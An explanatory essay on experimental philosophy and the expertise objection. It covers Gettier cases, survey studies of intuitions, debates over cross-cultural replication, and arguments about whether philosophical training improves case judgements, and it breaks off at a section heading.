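# Experimental philosophy and the expertise objection: can ordinary people's judgements settle philosophical questions?

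## Judging imagined cases, and asking the public to judge them

Experimental philosophy uses empirical methods, most often surveys built around short stories, to work on philosophical questions. It took its present form around 2001, when a few philosophers began asking people who had never studied philosophy to judge the imagined cases used in the discipline. Some of them concluded from the answers that philosophers had been relying on poor evidence. Critics replied that we can learn little about the judgements of trained philosophers from the answers of untrained people. Philosophers now call this reply the expertise objection. Assessing it requires understanding what philosophers do with an imagined case, and what changes when a researcher presents the same case to several hundred members of the public.

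### Smith, Jones and ten coins

According to one old account of knowledge, a person knows a claim if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it, meaning that she has good enough reasons. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that these conditions are not enough. He attributed versions of the account to two well-known philosophers of the day, Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer.

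In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them.

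Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and this is true because Smith himself will get the job and has ten coins. Whether he is justified depends on two assumptions that Gettier states at the start. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones getting the job. The second is that justification carries over when someone deduces one claim from another and accepts it on that basis. If both hold, Smith is justified, so the theory implies that he knows. Yet it seems plain that he doesn't, because he reached his belief by counting the coins in the wrong man's pocket and is right by luck. Philosophers now call any story in which a justified belief turns out true by luck a Gettier case.

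Written out, the argument has five steps.

1. If the theory is correct, then anyone in any possible situation who has a justified true belief has knowledge.
2. Smith's situation is possible.
3. In that situation Smith has a justified true belief about the man who will get the job.
4. In that situation Smith does not know it.
5. So a person could have a justified true belief without knowledge, and the theory is false.

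A theory of what knowledge is covers every possible case, so a single invented case like Smith's can refute it as well as a real one can. Smith's case shows that knowledge requires something besides truth, belief and justification, but all three may still be necessary.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 4. A defender of the theory could keep it by denying step 4 and insisting that Smith does know. Most philosophers don't do this, because step 4 seems right to them. Gettier does give a reason for his verdict, which is that Smith knows nothing about the coins that make his belief true. Philosophers still argue over whether step 4 rests on this reason or on its seeming right.

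In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases*, Joel Pust explains a problem that Timothy Williamson raised in 2007. Gettier's story is short, and readers can complete it in different ways. Smith might have separate evidence about the job and the coins, in which case he may know after all, or evidence that undermines what the president told him, in which case he isn't justified. Pust discusses six proposed repairs. The simplest, from Anna-Sara Malmgren, claims only that the story could be true in a way that leaves Smith with a justified true belief but not knowledge, which is enough for the refutation. But if readers complete the story differently, two people who give opposite verdicts on Smith may have judged different stories.

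### Intuitions and the method of cases

A case judgement is a verdict on an imagined case, such as "Smith does not know", however the person reached it. An intuition is a judgement that seems right on considering a case, before anyone gives an argument for it. Someone who works through a theory of evidence before concluding that Smith does not know has made a case judgement but has not, in this sense, reported an intuition.

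Philosophers disagree about what an intuition is, and Pust sorts the rival accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012). David Lewis thought intuitions were just opinions. Ernest Sosa thinks an intuition is something a person is disposed to believe merely because she understands it. George Bealer takes intuitions to be a distinct kind of conscious episode in which a claim seems true whether or not one believes it, much as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after one has measured them.

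The choice of definition affects what surveys can measure. If Lewis is right, a ticked box is a fairly direct report of an intuition, but if Sosa is right, a participant who has misunderstood the question has not reported one at all. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (Weinberg, Nichols and Stich, 2001), one of the papers that started the movement, defines an epistemic intuition (one about knowledge, justification and the like) as a spontaneous judgement about a specific case, which the person may be unable to justify. Surveys have some hope of measuring intuitions in this less demanding sense.

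The method of cases tests a philosophical theory by comparing what it implies about a case with our judgement of that case. Agreement counts for the theory and conflict counts against it. Philosophers use the method well beyond the theory of knowledge. In ethics, for instance, they use it to test act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's transplant case, a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy patient who is in for a routine check-up and use her organs to save five others. The theory seems to recommend the killing, but the textbook verdict, the one philosophy teaching treats as standard, is that the surgeon may not do it.

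A verdict of this sort is evidence, though other considerations can outweigh it. A determined utilitarian can't comfortably ignore it, but she may keep her theory and try to explain the verdict away, perhaps as the result of a squeamishness that is usually useful but misleads us in odd cases.

### The same story as a questionnaire

A philosopher using this method normally consults her own judgement, and perhaps asks colleagues or students about the case. An experimental philosopher writes up the case as a vignette, a story of about a paragraph, and adds a question with a fixed set of answers. She gives it to a sample of participants and, in most designs, compares the answers across different versions of the story.

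Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran a study of this kind with 4,724 participants in 19 regions of the world. It was a larger version of an experiment that John Turri and colleagues published in 2015. In Turri's story, a man named Darrel looks at an animal and correctly names its species, without realising that it is the only one of its kind among many animals of an almost identical species. The question is whether Darrel knows what he is looking at or only believes it.

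That is the Gettier version. The other versions are a "knowledge control" with no lookalikes, where Darrel is simply right, and an "ignorance control" where he is looking at a lookalike and is simply wrong.

The controls are needed because a percentage means little on its own. Suppose 60% of participants answer that Darrel knows. They may think luck doesn't prevent knowledge, they may use "know" loosely, or many may not have been reading. If answers to the Gettier version match answers to the knowledge control, the lookalikes made no difference. If they fall towards the ignorance control, luck made people less willing to say that Darrel knows.

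Turri's group found no significant gap between the Gettier version and the knowledge control. Hall and colleagues used three different stories, had the same people judge Gettier cases and controls, and found that participants were 1.86 times more likely to grant knowledge in the ordinary cases than in the Gettier cases. The gap varied between stories and was smallest for Darrel's, where it was about as large as in Turri's experiment. This suggests that Turri's experiment, with 98 people in the key comparison, was too small to show whether the gap was real. Darrel's luck also differs from Smith's, because Smith reasons from a falsehood, while Darrel looks straight at the right animal but might easily have looked at the wrong one. A single figure for the Gettier intuition may therefore average over cases that philosophers would want to distinguish.

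Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) distinguish three study designs in their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, *Experimental Philosophy*. A descriptive study gives everyone the same story, so it has no conditions to compare. In 2006, for example, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues told 86 people about a universe that replays identically, with a woman called Jill stealing the same necklace each time, and 66% answered that she stole it of her own free will. In a true experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions, so the groups differ only by chance apart from the version they read. A quasi-experiment compares people by a trait they already have, such as culture or personality. Because researchers cannot assign these traits at random, a difference between two groups may come from something else that separates them.

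Studies that vary how cases are presented can detect order effects and framing effects. An order effect is a change in judgement caused by which case a person sees first. For example, someone might deny that Smith knows after reading a clear case of knowledge, but grant that he knows after reading about a lucky guess. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording that leaves the facts unchanged, as when people prefer a rescue plan that "saves 200 of 600" to the same plan when it "lets 400 of 600 die". Order and wording are irrelevant factors because neither affects whether Smith knows or whether the plan is a good one.

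Real examples of framing effects are often less clear-cut. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. When asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. When told about a man in that universe who burns his family to death, only 28% denied that he was fully responsible. Sytsma and colleagues call this a framing effect, but the second question also introduces a murderer, so more than the wording changed.

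### What an answer is evidence of

Suppose a careful study finds that 70% of people judge that Smith has only a belief, not knowledge. This result could be interpreted in at least three ways.

The modest conclusion is about what people think. Even this takes an inference, because participants may guess, misread the question, add their own details to the story or use the word "know" loosely. People at a racetrack, for example, say they knew all along that a horse would win when they mean only that they felt sure. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich included a question about a coin toss to exclude participants who use the word this way.

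A more ambitious reading takes the answers as evidence of which cases people's concept of knowledge covers, including cases nobody asked them about. Goldman and Pust (1998), in *Philosophical Theory and Intuitional Evidence*, defend this reading for intuitions generally. They hold that a type of mental state is a basic source of evidence only if it reliably indicates the truth of its content, and that intuitions best meet this standard if we take them to be about the person's own concept. A person's concept of knowledge presumably helps to produce her verdict on Smith, so the verdict should carry information about the concept. It is harder to explain how the verdict could carry information about anything outside her head.

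Many philosophers want to know what knowledge itself is, whatever anyone's concept of it happens to be. In *Philosophical Intuitions*, Fedyk (2009) illustrates the difference between a concept and the thing itself with an example from physics. Hadrons are particles made of quarks, and he knows little else about them. If someone showed him a series of particles and asked which were hadrons, his answers would reveal something about his concept but nothing reliable about hadrons. A trained physicist's answers would reveal both, because her training has fitted her concept to the particles.

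Fedyk also distinguishes between one person's concept, the prevailing conception (the statistically normal one), and the correct concept. A survey is a good way to find the prevailing conception, but drawing conclusions about the things being classified also requires the premise that people's concept fits them. If a survey found that most people count mushrooms as plants, that premise would be false, because mushrooms are not plants.

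Whether it is false of knowledge or moral responsibility is much less clear, because we have no instrument for examining either. In some subjects the gap may close because ordinary practice settles the facts. If everyone counts Saturday as part of the weekend, it is. So the same 70% can matter a great deal to one philosopher and hardly at all to another, depending on what each is trying to find out. Stephen Stich, in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?*, thinks it rather silly to argue over which project epistemologists are really pursuing. Some say they study the nature of knowledge and others say they study the concept, and he sees no reason to doubt either group.

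### The wider field

Much experimental philosophy does not ask people to judge imagined cases. On the narrow conception, common in the early years, the field is the experimental study of intuitions. Sytsma and colleagues prefer a broad conception that includes any systematic observation used to test empirical claims arising in philosophy. Their main example is a 2009 study by Eric Schwitzgebel, who wondered whether studying ethics makes people behave better, as Aristotle seems to have assumed. He checked 32 academic libraries for missing books and found that ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books from other areas of philosophy. The study used no vignettes and did not examine intuitions, though one can doubt that missing books are a fair measure of virtue.

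Even studies that collect intuitions probably aim, for the most part, to explain them rather than to assess their worth as evidence. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe, for instance, described a machine that short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, though only the black wire is supposed to touch it. People's agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. The question is why breaking a rule should affect judgements about causes.

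The dispute over expertise therefore concerns only a minority of the field, the part that asks how good case judgements are as evidence. Some experimental philosophers argue that judgements which shift with irrelevant factors are poor evidence. Defenders of the expertise objection answer that judging cases takes training, as reading an X-ray does. Others reply that the survey participants correspond to the X-ray and the experimenter to its trained reader. Still others hold that philosophers' skill lies in argument, so their theories never rested on intuitions.

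## The case for collecting ordinary people's judgements

Experimental philosophers have given two reasons for surveying people who have never studied philosophy. The constructive argument is that philosophers often make claims about what people in general would judge, and someone should check those claims on a proper sample. The variation argument is that surveys show that case judgements vary with irrelevant factors and are therefore poor evidence. People often confuse the two arguments because one survey can serve both. But those who accept the constructive argument want to find out what ordinary people think so that philosophers can use it, whereas those who accept the variation argument doubt that philosophers should use such judgements at all, or at least in the way they now do.

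### Checking what "people" would say

Philosophers often write "we would say" or "people would judge" without explaining how they know. Robert Kane, who writes on free will, claimed in 1999 that "most ordinary people start out as natural incompatibilists", meaning that they at first think nobody is free if earlier events determine everything. Nahmias and colleagues wrote their story about Jill and the necklace partly to test this claim.

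Surveys sometimes fail to support philosophers' claims about what ordinary people would say. Many philosophers have held that ordinary speakers become less willing to say that someone knows something as the consequences of her being wrong get worse, and they spent years debating how to explain this. David Rose and colleagues surveyed 3,530 people in 19 countries and, according to Stich and Machery's *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), found virtually no sign of the effect. A philosopher can still believe that the stakes affect what a person knows, but she can no longer support this by citing what everyone would say.

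Frank Jackson accepts part of the constructive argument. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he treats the analysis of folk concepts, the ones ordinary people use, as a central part of philosophy, and he agrees that it is an empirical question what intuitions people have. But he thinks philosophers can usually answer it without a formal survey. They can consult their own intuitions, and anyone who presents Gettier's cases to a class is "doing their own bit of fieldwork". He says teachers know that students nearly always give the textbook answer.

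Sytsma and colleagues explain why a careful researcher would want more than a show of hands. Students can see how everyone else is voting, and they may side with the teacher who marks their essays. A teacher who expects a certain verdict may also overestimate the number of hands. Individual questionnaires, exact tallies and a neutral person to hand out the forms would deal with most of these problems. Jackson's students may well have agreed with him, but a show of hands can look unanimous when the students' private opinions are not. A class is also a small and unusual group from which to generalise about people.

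A philosopher who studies knowledge itself, and makes no claims about what people would say, can accept all of this without changing her methods, but the variation argument is meant to challenge her too.

### The variation argument

Written out, the argument has five steps.

1. Philosophers treat verdicts on imagined cases as evidence for or against their theories.
2. For some of these cases, people's verdicts vary with an irrelevant factor, such as which case they read first.
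3. A verdict that varies in this way is poor evidence, because something other than the facts of the case helped to produce it.
4. Philosophers can't reliably tell, before anyone runs the experiment, which verdicts vary in this way.
5. So philosophers shouldn't rely on untested verdicts as they now routinely do.

Step 4 generalizes from a few unreliable verdicts to the whole method. If philosophers could identify the unreliable verdicts in advance, they could drop those and keep the rest. Jennifer Wright reported in 2010 that people are more confident of stable verdicts than of verdicts that shift, which suggests that low confidence might help identify the unreliable ones. As Sytsma and colleagues point out, the argument's force also depends on how often tested verdicts vary. If only one case in fifty does, it is still reasonable to rely on an untested verdict.

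Step 3 is easy to accept when the factor is question order, but harder when it is the respondent's culture. If people in two countries disagree about Smith, one group may be mistaken, but the two groups may also have slightly different concepts, and each could be right about its own. Defenders of the variation argument reply that philosophers would then need a reason to study their own concept rather than someone else's, and few have offered one.

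The argument has a moderate and a radical version. Weinberg and Alexander (2025) defend the moderate one in *Standing Up for Philosophy*. They think the debate has gone wrong by focusing on whether intuitions are reliable enough to give us knowledge. They ask instead what experiments can add to the method of cases, and answer that experiments can catch errors a philosopher thinking alone would miss. On this version, philosophers may keep judging cases, but they should test the verdicts that matter.

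Edouard Machery defends the radical version in *Philosophy within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He argues that verdicts on the cases philosophers care about are so unreliable that we should suspend judgement about those cases. Theories that are supposed to hold in every possible situation depend heavily on verdicts about unusual cases, so he concludes that we cannot answer many traditional questions and that philosophers should turn to others. In a review of the book in the London Review of Books, Kieran Setiya placed Machery in a line of reformers, including A. J. Ayer, who wanted their colleagues to do more worthwhile work. The radical version needs a much stronger second step, since a few variable verdicts would not justify giving up on cases altogether.

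The effects of order and wording are also a problem for the constructive argument. A larger sample corrects for the quirks of one philosopher or one seminar, but not for a bias that everyone shares. If order and wording distort most people's verdicts, polling ten thousand people will only measure the distortion more precisely.

### Two founding studies

In a study published in 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave a Gettier case to students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that her Buick has been stolen and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

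Of 66 students with Western backgrounds, 74% gave the textbook answer, that Bob only believes it. Only 43% of the 23 East Asian students and 39% of the 23 students with backgrounds in the Indian subcontinent agreed. Jackson would apparently have got different results with a different class. But the last two groups were small. If two more East Asian students had given the textbook answer, it would have been the majority answer in that group.

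In 2004 Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich did something similar for the theory of names. According to descriptivism, a name refers to whoever fits the description that the speaker associates with it. According to the causal-historical view, which Saul Kripke made popular, it refers to the person at the start of the chain of uses through which the name reached the speaker. Kripke's test case is an invented story about the mathematician Kurt Gödel. The only thing John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact a man called Schmidt found the proof, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. A descriptivist should say that when John uses the name "Gödel", he is talking about Schmidt. Most philosophers think he is talking about the man who stole the proof.

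The researchers gave two stories of this type to each of 71 students, some at Rutgers and the rest in Hong Kong. The Rutgers students gave the causal-historical answer about 57% of the time and the Hong Kong students about 32% of the time. The groups showed no such difference on a second pair of stories, in which the description attached to a name fits nobody.

These two papers did much to make the variation argument famous. Experimental philosophers were influenced by cultural psychologists such as Richard Nisbett, who had reported that people in East Asia and the West differ in how they perceive and reason, and the results seemed to extend that pattern to philosophy.

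### What later studies found

Later studies have not confirmed the cultural difference in Gettier judgements reported in 2001. In 2015, Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the Buick study and found no cultural difference, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost reached the same result. Machery and 46 co-authors then put Gettier cases to 2,230 people in 23 countries and found the textbook verdict widely shared. Stich and Machery, who both co-wrote founding studies, accept that the 2001 result did not replicate.

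Machery, Stich and colleagues (2018), in *Gettier Was Framed!*, give detailed figures for four countries. In one of their stories, Paul's wife Mary is late home, so he rings a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones. That patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. Participants first answered yes or no to whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital. They then chose whether it was better to say that he knows it or that he feels as if he knows it but doesn't actually know it. The researchers kept 350 of the 520 participants, excluding anyone who misunderstood a story or thought that a character's belief was unjustified. The second exclusion is reasonable, because someone who thinks Paul's belief is unjustified isn't judging a Gettier case.

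| Country | People | Denied knowledge, yes-or-no question | Denied knowledge, "feels as if he knows" question |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 92 | 72.8% | 85.9% |
| Brazil | 47 | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| Japan | 142 | 78.2% | 89.4% |
| India | 69 | 36.2% | 88.4% |

The four groups answer the second question alike, but on the first, which is a plain yes-or-no question, the Indian participants seem to disagree with everyone else. Machery and colleagues suspect the translation. The Bengali verb *jáná* doesn't always mark the difference between knowing and believing, so a plain question with that verb may amount to asking whether Paul has the belief. A researcher who had used only the yes-or-no question would have reported a large cultural difference. The groups are also convenience samples, with law students from Brazil and paid online workers from the United States, so we can learn little about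 whole countries from the percentages.

The same experiment also provided new evidence for the variation argument. Participants read the hospital story, then a story about a woman with a justified but false belief that a stone is a diamond, and then a second Gettier case, in which Wanda reads the right time off a clock that stopped two days earlier. On the second question, 89.1% denied knowledge in the hospital case, but only 52.3% did so in the clock case. The two stories differ in content as well as position, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the story, but the group's follow-up experiment found evidence of both. The researchers suggest that people compare each belief with a typical example of knowledge, and that reading about a false belief makes truth seem especially important. When Wanda's belief then turns out true, it looks more like knowledge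 than it otherwise would.

Other experimenters had already found order effects in ethics. Lanteri and colleagues asked people whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. When people read this case first, 94% approved, but only 78% approved after reading about pushing someone off a footbridge to save the others. Whether philosophers resist such effects better than the public is a separate question.

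The study of names has held up better, though the difference between Western and Asian participants has shrunk. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) reanalysed data that Noah van Dongen and colleagues had gathered from many later experiments. On Gödel stories, a little more than half of Western participants give the causal-historical answer, and a little less than half of Asian participants do. Across all kinds of story, the figures are 56% and 45%. Some stories produce a difference in the opposite direction, so part of the original gap may have come from details of the Gödel story, such as its theme of stolen credit.

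Knobe accepts that a difference between cultures remains, but he is more struck by how much people disagree within each culture. If the question has a single correct answer, at most 56% of the Western responses can be correct, even though the respondents are competent speakers judging their own language. Someone could use that figure, without appealing to cultural differences, to argue that verdicts about names are poor evidence.

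### Thirty studies against a hundred

In 2019 Joshua Knobe argued that philosophical intuitions are remarkably similar across demographic groups. He cited 30 studies by 91 researchers with 12,696 participants and called the combined results "downright shocking". Stich and Machery accused him of cherry-picking. They compiled a table of 100 studies that all report demographic differences in philosophical intuitions. Those studies involved 205 researchers and more than 40 million participants. Knobe's references include only four of the papers in the table.

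The figure of 40 million overstates the number of participants. Of that total, 39.61 million comes from the Moral Machine experiment, in which visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The Moral Machine team reported that number as a count of decisions, and most visitors made several. Stich and Machery call their total misleading and note that, without the three largest studies, the other 97 have just over 93,000 participants. That is still about seven times Knobe's total.

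Both counts can be right, partly because the two sides counted different things. Knobe mainly looked at differences between groups such as cultures, genders and age bands. Stich and Machery also included personality, thinking style, working memory and sensitivity to disgust, because they thought variation with any of these could support the variation argument. In his 2021 paper Knobe agreed that intuitions vary with personality and thinking style, and claimed stability only for demographic groups in the ordinary sense, which removes much of the apparent conflict.

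Both sides can cite the same paper. One of the hundred studies in Stich and Machery's table is Kim and Yuan's replication, "No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition", which is included because of a difference mentioned in a footnote. Another is a study of 8,778 people by Konika Banerjee and colleagues, whose title describes moral judgements as "robust" across gender, education, politics and religion. It is included because of a gender difference. With thousands of participants, researchers can detect very small differences between groups, even when most members of both groups give the same answers. The table doesn't include effect sizes, because many of the original papers didn't report them.

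A list of studies that found differences doesn't show how often researchers look for differences and find none, and Knobe's list has the opposite gap. More usefully, Toni Adleberg and colleagues in 2015 tested fourteen cases for which other researchers had suggested a gender difference. Women and men differed on only one, about whether you can know that you are not a brain in a vat. Because researchers already suspected a difference in these cases, one in fourteen may well overestimate how often gender differences occur in general. Nobody has tested for cultural differences in this way on a comparable scale.

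Stich and Machery rightly point out that the failed replications Knobe cites all concern two deliberately provocative papers, the one from 2001 and one from 2013 on gender, which other researchers went out of their way to repeat. As far as they know, nobody has tried to replicate the studies Knobe cites for similarity across cultures or between children and adults, so we don't know how well those findings would hold up if repeated.

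On balance, the evidence supports Knobe on the size of cultural, gender and age differences in the cases that made the variation argument famous, but it supports Stich and Machery's narrower claim that such differences exist for a good number of cases. The moderate version of the variation argument needs only this narrower claim and step 4. The radical version needs frequent, large variation, which cultural differences no longer seem to provide, so Machery now has to rely more on order and framing effects.

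The correlations with thinking style are harder to interpret. People who score higher on a test of reflectiveness, in which the tempting answer to each puzzle is wrong, are more likely to give the textbook verdict on Gettier cases. Stich and Machery treat reflectiveness as one more variable that affects verdicts. But it may well be relevant to whether a verdict is true. If reflective people tend to give the textbook verdict, that could be evidence for it, and this variation would then not be the kind that step 3 is about.

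### When one person has both intuitions

Knobe (2026) hypothesizes in *Conflicting Intuitions* that when 60% of participants pick one answer and 40% pick the other, most of them have an intuition for each answer. They choose differently when the survey requires them to pick one. Both sides of the debate had mostly assumed that the two groups have different intuitions, which Knobe argues is usually wrong.

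One example is the ship of Theseus. An owner replaces a boat's planks one by one over thirty years and keeps the old planks, and someone then builds another boat from them. Rose and colleagues asked people in 22 countries which boat is the original. In about half of their samples, between 60% and 70% chose the repaired boat, and a large minority chose the rebuilt one. Vilius Dranseika later gave participants more options, and most chose the option that it makes sense to call either boat the original. One explained that he "completely" got both sides.

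People also give mixed answers when one survey includes several questions from the same debate. Knobe finds this in studies of free will and of how to apply legal rules, where most participants agree with statements from both camps or switch sides from case to case. Most of the psychological theories that experimental philosophers have proposed for such puzzles already assume that each person has two processes pulling in opposite directions. If both processes run to completion, the person should have both intuitions.

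Knobe rates the evidence as moderate, which seems about right. Agreeing that it "makes sense to say" something of both boats is weaker than feeling that both claims are true, and some participants may have chosen the option that accepts both simply because it was offered. Knobe also mentions a rival explanation that nobody has properly tested, in which each person has only one intuition per case but leans one way on some cases and the other way on others. He limits the hypothesis to questions that philosophers have disputed for a very long time. It may not hold where nearly all philosophers agree, so it has little bearing on the Gettier verdict.

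Where the hypothesis is true, it changes how we should read differences between groups. Stich and Machery's table includes a 2015 analysis of 6,100 participants by Rebecca Friesdorf and colleagues, in which men were more willing than women to accept harming one person to save several. On Knobe's reading, men feel the pull against harming the one just as women do, but settle the conflict differently. He allows that some group differences go deeper than this. In a study of brain swaps, people with less education were more likely to think that a person's obligations stay with the body, perhaps because they know less about what the brain does.

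The hypothesis also led Knobe to correct himself. After his earlier papers, Jonathan Weinberg pointed out to him that if half of every culture gives one answer and half gives the other, some factor that researchers haven't yet found must explain the difference. Intuitions that look stable across cultures could vary greatly with that factor. Knobe conceded the point. But if everyone shares the same pair of conflicting intuitions, the intuitions are stable in a deeper sense, and the unknown factor affects only which one a person goes with.

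The main consequence for the constructive argument is that the headline percentage matters much less. Suppose a philosopher has both intuitions, thinks about the problem for years and sides with one, then learns that 79% of the public chose the other. If those people started from the same two intuitions and chose between them in a few seconds, their choice gives her little reason to change her mind. She still has a reason to run surveys, but they should test whether most people feel the conflict, which she can't learn from a question that allows only one answer. A conflict found in many cultures is probably more than a quirk of her own upbringing, and so a better sign that the problem is deep. It may also support theories on which both intuitions are true in different senses. When Knobe described a kind man who becomes cruel after a head injury, participants tended to agree that he is still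 the same man in one sense but not in a deeper sense.

Knobe's account only partly weakens the variation argument. The argument's best-known evidence was that people in different groups have different intuitions, and on Knobe's account many of those people have the same ones. But philosophers usually argue against a theory by citing a single verdict, such as "this is the same ship". If that verdict results from a conflict within a person, and if gender or thinking style can affect the outcome, then the verdict still varies with things that may have nothing to do with ships. Weinberg and Alexander already count cases that divide a single person as "inconclusive", alongside cases that divide cultures.

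Knobe himself points out that when two intuitions can't both be true, a philosopher can't defend either one simply by saying that it seems right. She has to give some further reason for preferring it, and counting how many people chose each side in the surveys doesn't provide one.

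## The argument that judging cases takes training

Kit Fine, who works on metaphysics and logic, gave a short version of the expertise objection in a 2012 interview. He used a comparison with X-rays that can be read in two different ways.

### What Fine said about X-rays

Richard Marshall, who interviewed Fine for the magazine 3:AM, suggested that experimental philosophers might ask the public whether mathematics is a priori, meaning that we can know it without relying on any particular experience. Fine replied that he would happily leave his armchair if that helped to answer his questions, but he couldn't see how it would. He said that physicists don't ask the public to look down telescopes, mathematicians don't ask the public to assess their axioms, and nobody asks the public to read X-rays, because it takes training to tell whether a blotch on the film is significant. He thought the same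 was true of philosophers' intuitions: "One needs skill and training to know what to make of them".

Fine may have meant that training gives people better intuitions. A radiologist sees a fracture where the patient sees a grey smear, and perhaps a philosopher sees that Smith lacks knowledge where a beginner thinks Smith has it. Or he may have meant that training teaches people to interpret intuitions, whoever has them, much as a radiologist works out what a film shows.

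His words support both readings. The comparison with axioms suggests that philosophers have better intuitions, because we trust mathematicians' own sense of what is plausible. So does his warning against relying on the "untutored judgments of ordinary folk". But "what to make of them" sounds like interpretation. Earlier in the interview he had also called common sense "the data of philosophy", which a philosopher should no more ignore than a scientist should ignore observations. When Brian Leiter posted the exchange on his blog, Leiter Reports, under the heading *So what the heck is "metaphysics"?*, one reader asked whether these remarks were consistent. Another answered that they were, since common sense could supply the data and training was needed to work out how the data bear on a question.

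Only the claim that trained people have better intuitions gives Fine a reason to object to surveys. If ordinary people's intuitions are data that need skilled interpretation, a survey is one way to collect them, and the experimenter, usually a trained philosopher, can interpret them. Another reader pointed out that Fine was answering a narrow question. Hardly anyone thinks a poll could settle whether mathematics is a priori, and experimental philosophers don't run such polls.

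Christopher Hitchcock, commenting on the same post, offered a rival comparison. To find out whether Prozac works, we give it to people who, ideally, don't know whether they are taking it, rather than giving it to executives of the company that makes it and asking how they feel. Fine's comparison depends on the assumption that training mainly makes a judge more accurate, and Hitchcock's on the assumption that it mainly gives her a stake in the result, but neither comparison shows which is true of philosophers.

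### Training as a way to sharpen judgement

Steven Hales claims that training improves intuitions. In *Relativism and the Foundations of Philosophy* (2006), he points out that scientists have hunches about how physical systems will behave, and that we rightly trust a physicist's hunches more than those of an undergraduate or a stranger at a bus station, because the physicist's education has made them better. Hales thinks that professional philosophers' intuitions about what is possible or necessary are more reliable than other people's for the same reason. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that education can only contaminate a judgement. But physicists regularly learn from experiments when their hunches are wrong, and it isn't obvious how philosophers would learn this about their intuitions.

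Hales also holds that intuition is a faculty much like sense perception. In *Three Arguments against the Expertise Defense*, Mizrahi uses this comparison against him. He argues that the sky still looks blue to an expert on the atmosphere, so training doesn't change how things look, and that if intuitions resemble perceptions, training shouldn't change how cases strike us either. This seems too quick, because colour perception is unusually resistant to training. Radiologists learn to see things on a film that they once missed, which is why Fine's example is a natural one. The comparison therefore doesn't help either side until we know whether judging a case is more like seeing blue or more like reading a film.

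In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson compares philosophy students with law students. Law students learn which details matter by analysing hypothetical cases, deciding for instance whether a careless driver in an invented story was negligent. Philosophy students, he says, likewise learn to apply general terms to particular examples with attention to the subtleties. He adds that trained philosophers seem to disagree about thought experiments less than beginners do. On his view, we judge imagined cases with the same ability we use every day to think about what would have happened if things had gone differently, and philosophical training refines that ability rather than creating a special faculty of intuition. This makes his version of the argument more believable than one that gives philosophers a sense other people lack, but it also narrows the gap between philosophers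 and the public.

Michael Devitt applies the argument to the theory of names, where the Gödel studies had found a difference between participants at Rutgers and in Hong Kong. In "Experimental Semantics" (2011), he treats intuitions about reference as quick empirical judgements, like a fossil hunter's judgement that a bit of white in the rock is a jawbone. Such judgements improve with experience and with better theory. So where philosophers of language and the public disagree, Devitt prefers the philosophers' intuitions, because he thinks philosophers are much more expert, though still not very expert. He also thinks that the public does well enough on everyday cases, and that the evidence against descriptivism never depended on cases as fanciful as the Gödel story. For example, most people who use the name "Feynman" could say only that he was some physicist or other, yet they refer to Feynman.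 The expertise objection usually serves to protect philosophers' intuitions, but Devitt thinks it would be best to rely less on anyone's intuitions and to study how people actually use names.

Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, works out the comparison with mathematics in most detail. He imagines asking people in a New York park which of two series has more members:

- 0, 1, 2, 3, …
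- 1, 3, 5, 7, …

Ludwig guesses that most people would pick the top series, since it includes every number in the bottom one and more besides. He also guesses that students at MIT would mostly give a different answer from students at an art school. In fact, neither series has more numbers. Each number *n* in the top series pairs off with 2*n* + 1 in the bottom one, so 0 goes with 1, 1 with 3 and 2 with 5, and nothing is left over on either side. Nobody would conclude from such a survey that mathematicians had been relying on bad evidence, or that the people in the park had a different concept of number. Ludwig thinks that mathematical training makes people more sensitive to the structure of concepts they already have. He says that we need a discipline that does this for the concepts in philosophers' thought experiments, and that philosophy is that discipline.

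The example is a good one, but it persuades mostly by pairing a mathematical case with a philosophical one. We trust the mathematician over the crowd because she can show the crowd why it is wrong. It is much harder to find a way to show people that they have misjudged Gettier's case of Smith and the coins.

Ludwig tries to supply something of the kind for the Gödel case. Participants had to say whom John "is talking about" when he uses the name. Ludwig says this question doesn't distinguish whom John means to talk about from whom the name refers to in the language he is speaking, a distinction any philosopher of language would notice at once. Once we separate them, he thinks, only one answer is possible. John got the name from people who were using it for the man who stole the manuscript, and he is passing on what they told him, so the name refers to the thief when John uses it too. A descriptivist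 would probably reply that this assumes what is in dispute, namely that a name keeps its bearer when it passes to someone who knows only the false description. Either way, Ludwig is now giving an argument about John, which someone with no training could follow and assess, though she might not have thought of it herself.

### Whether the public is answering the same question

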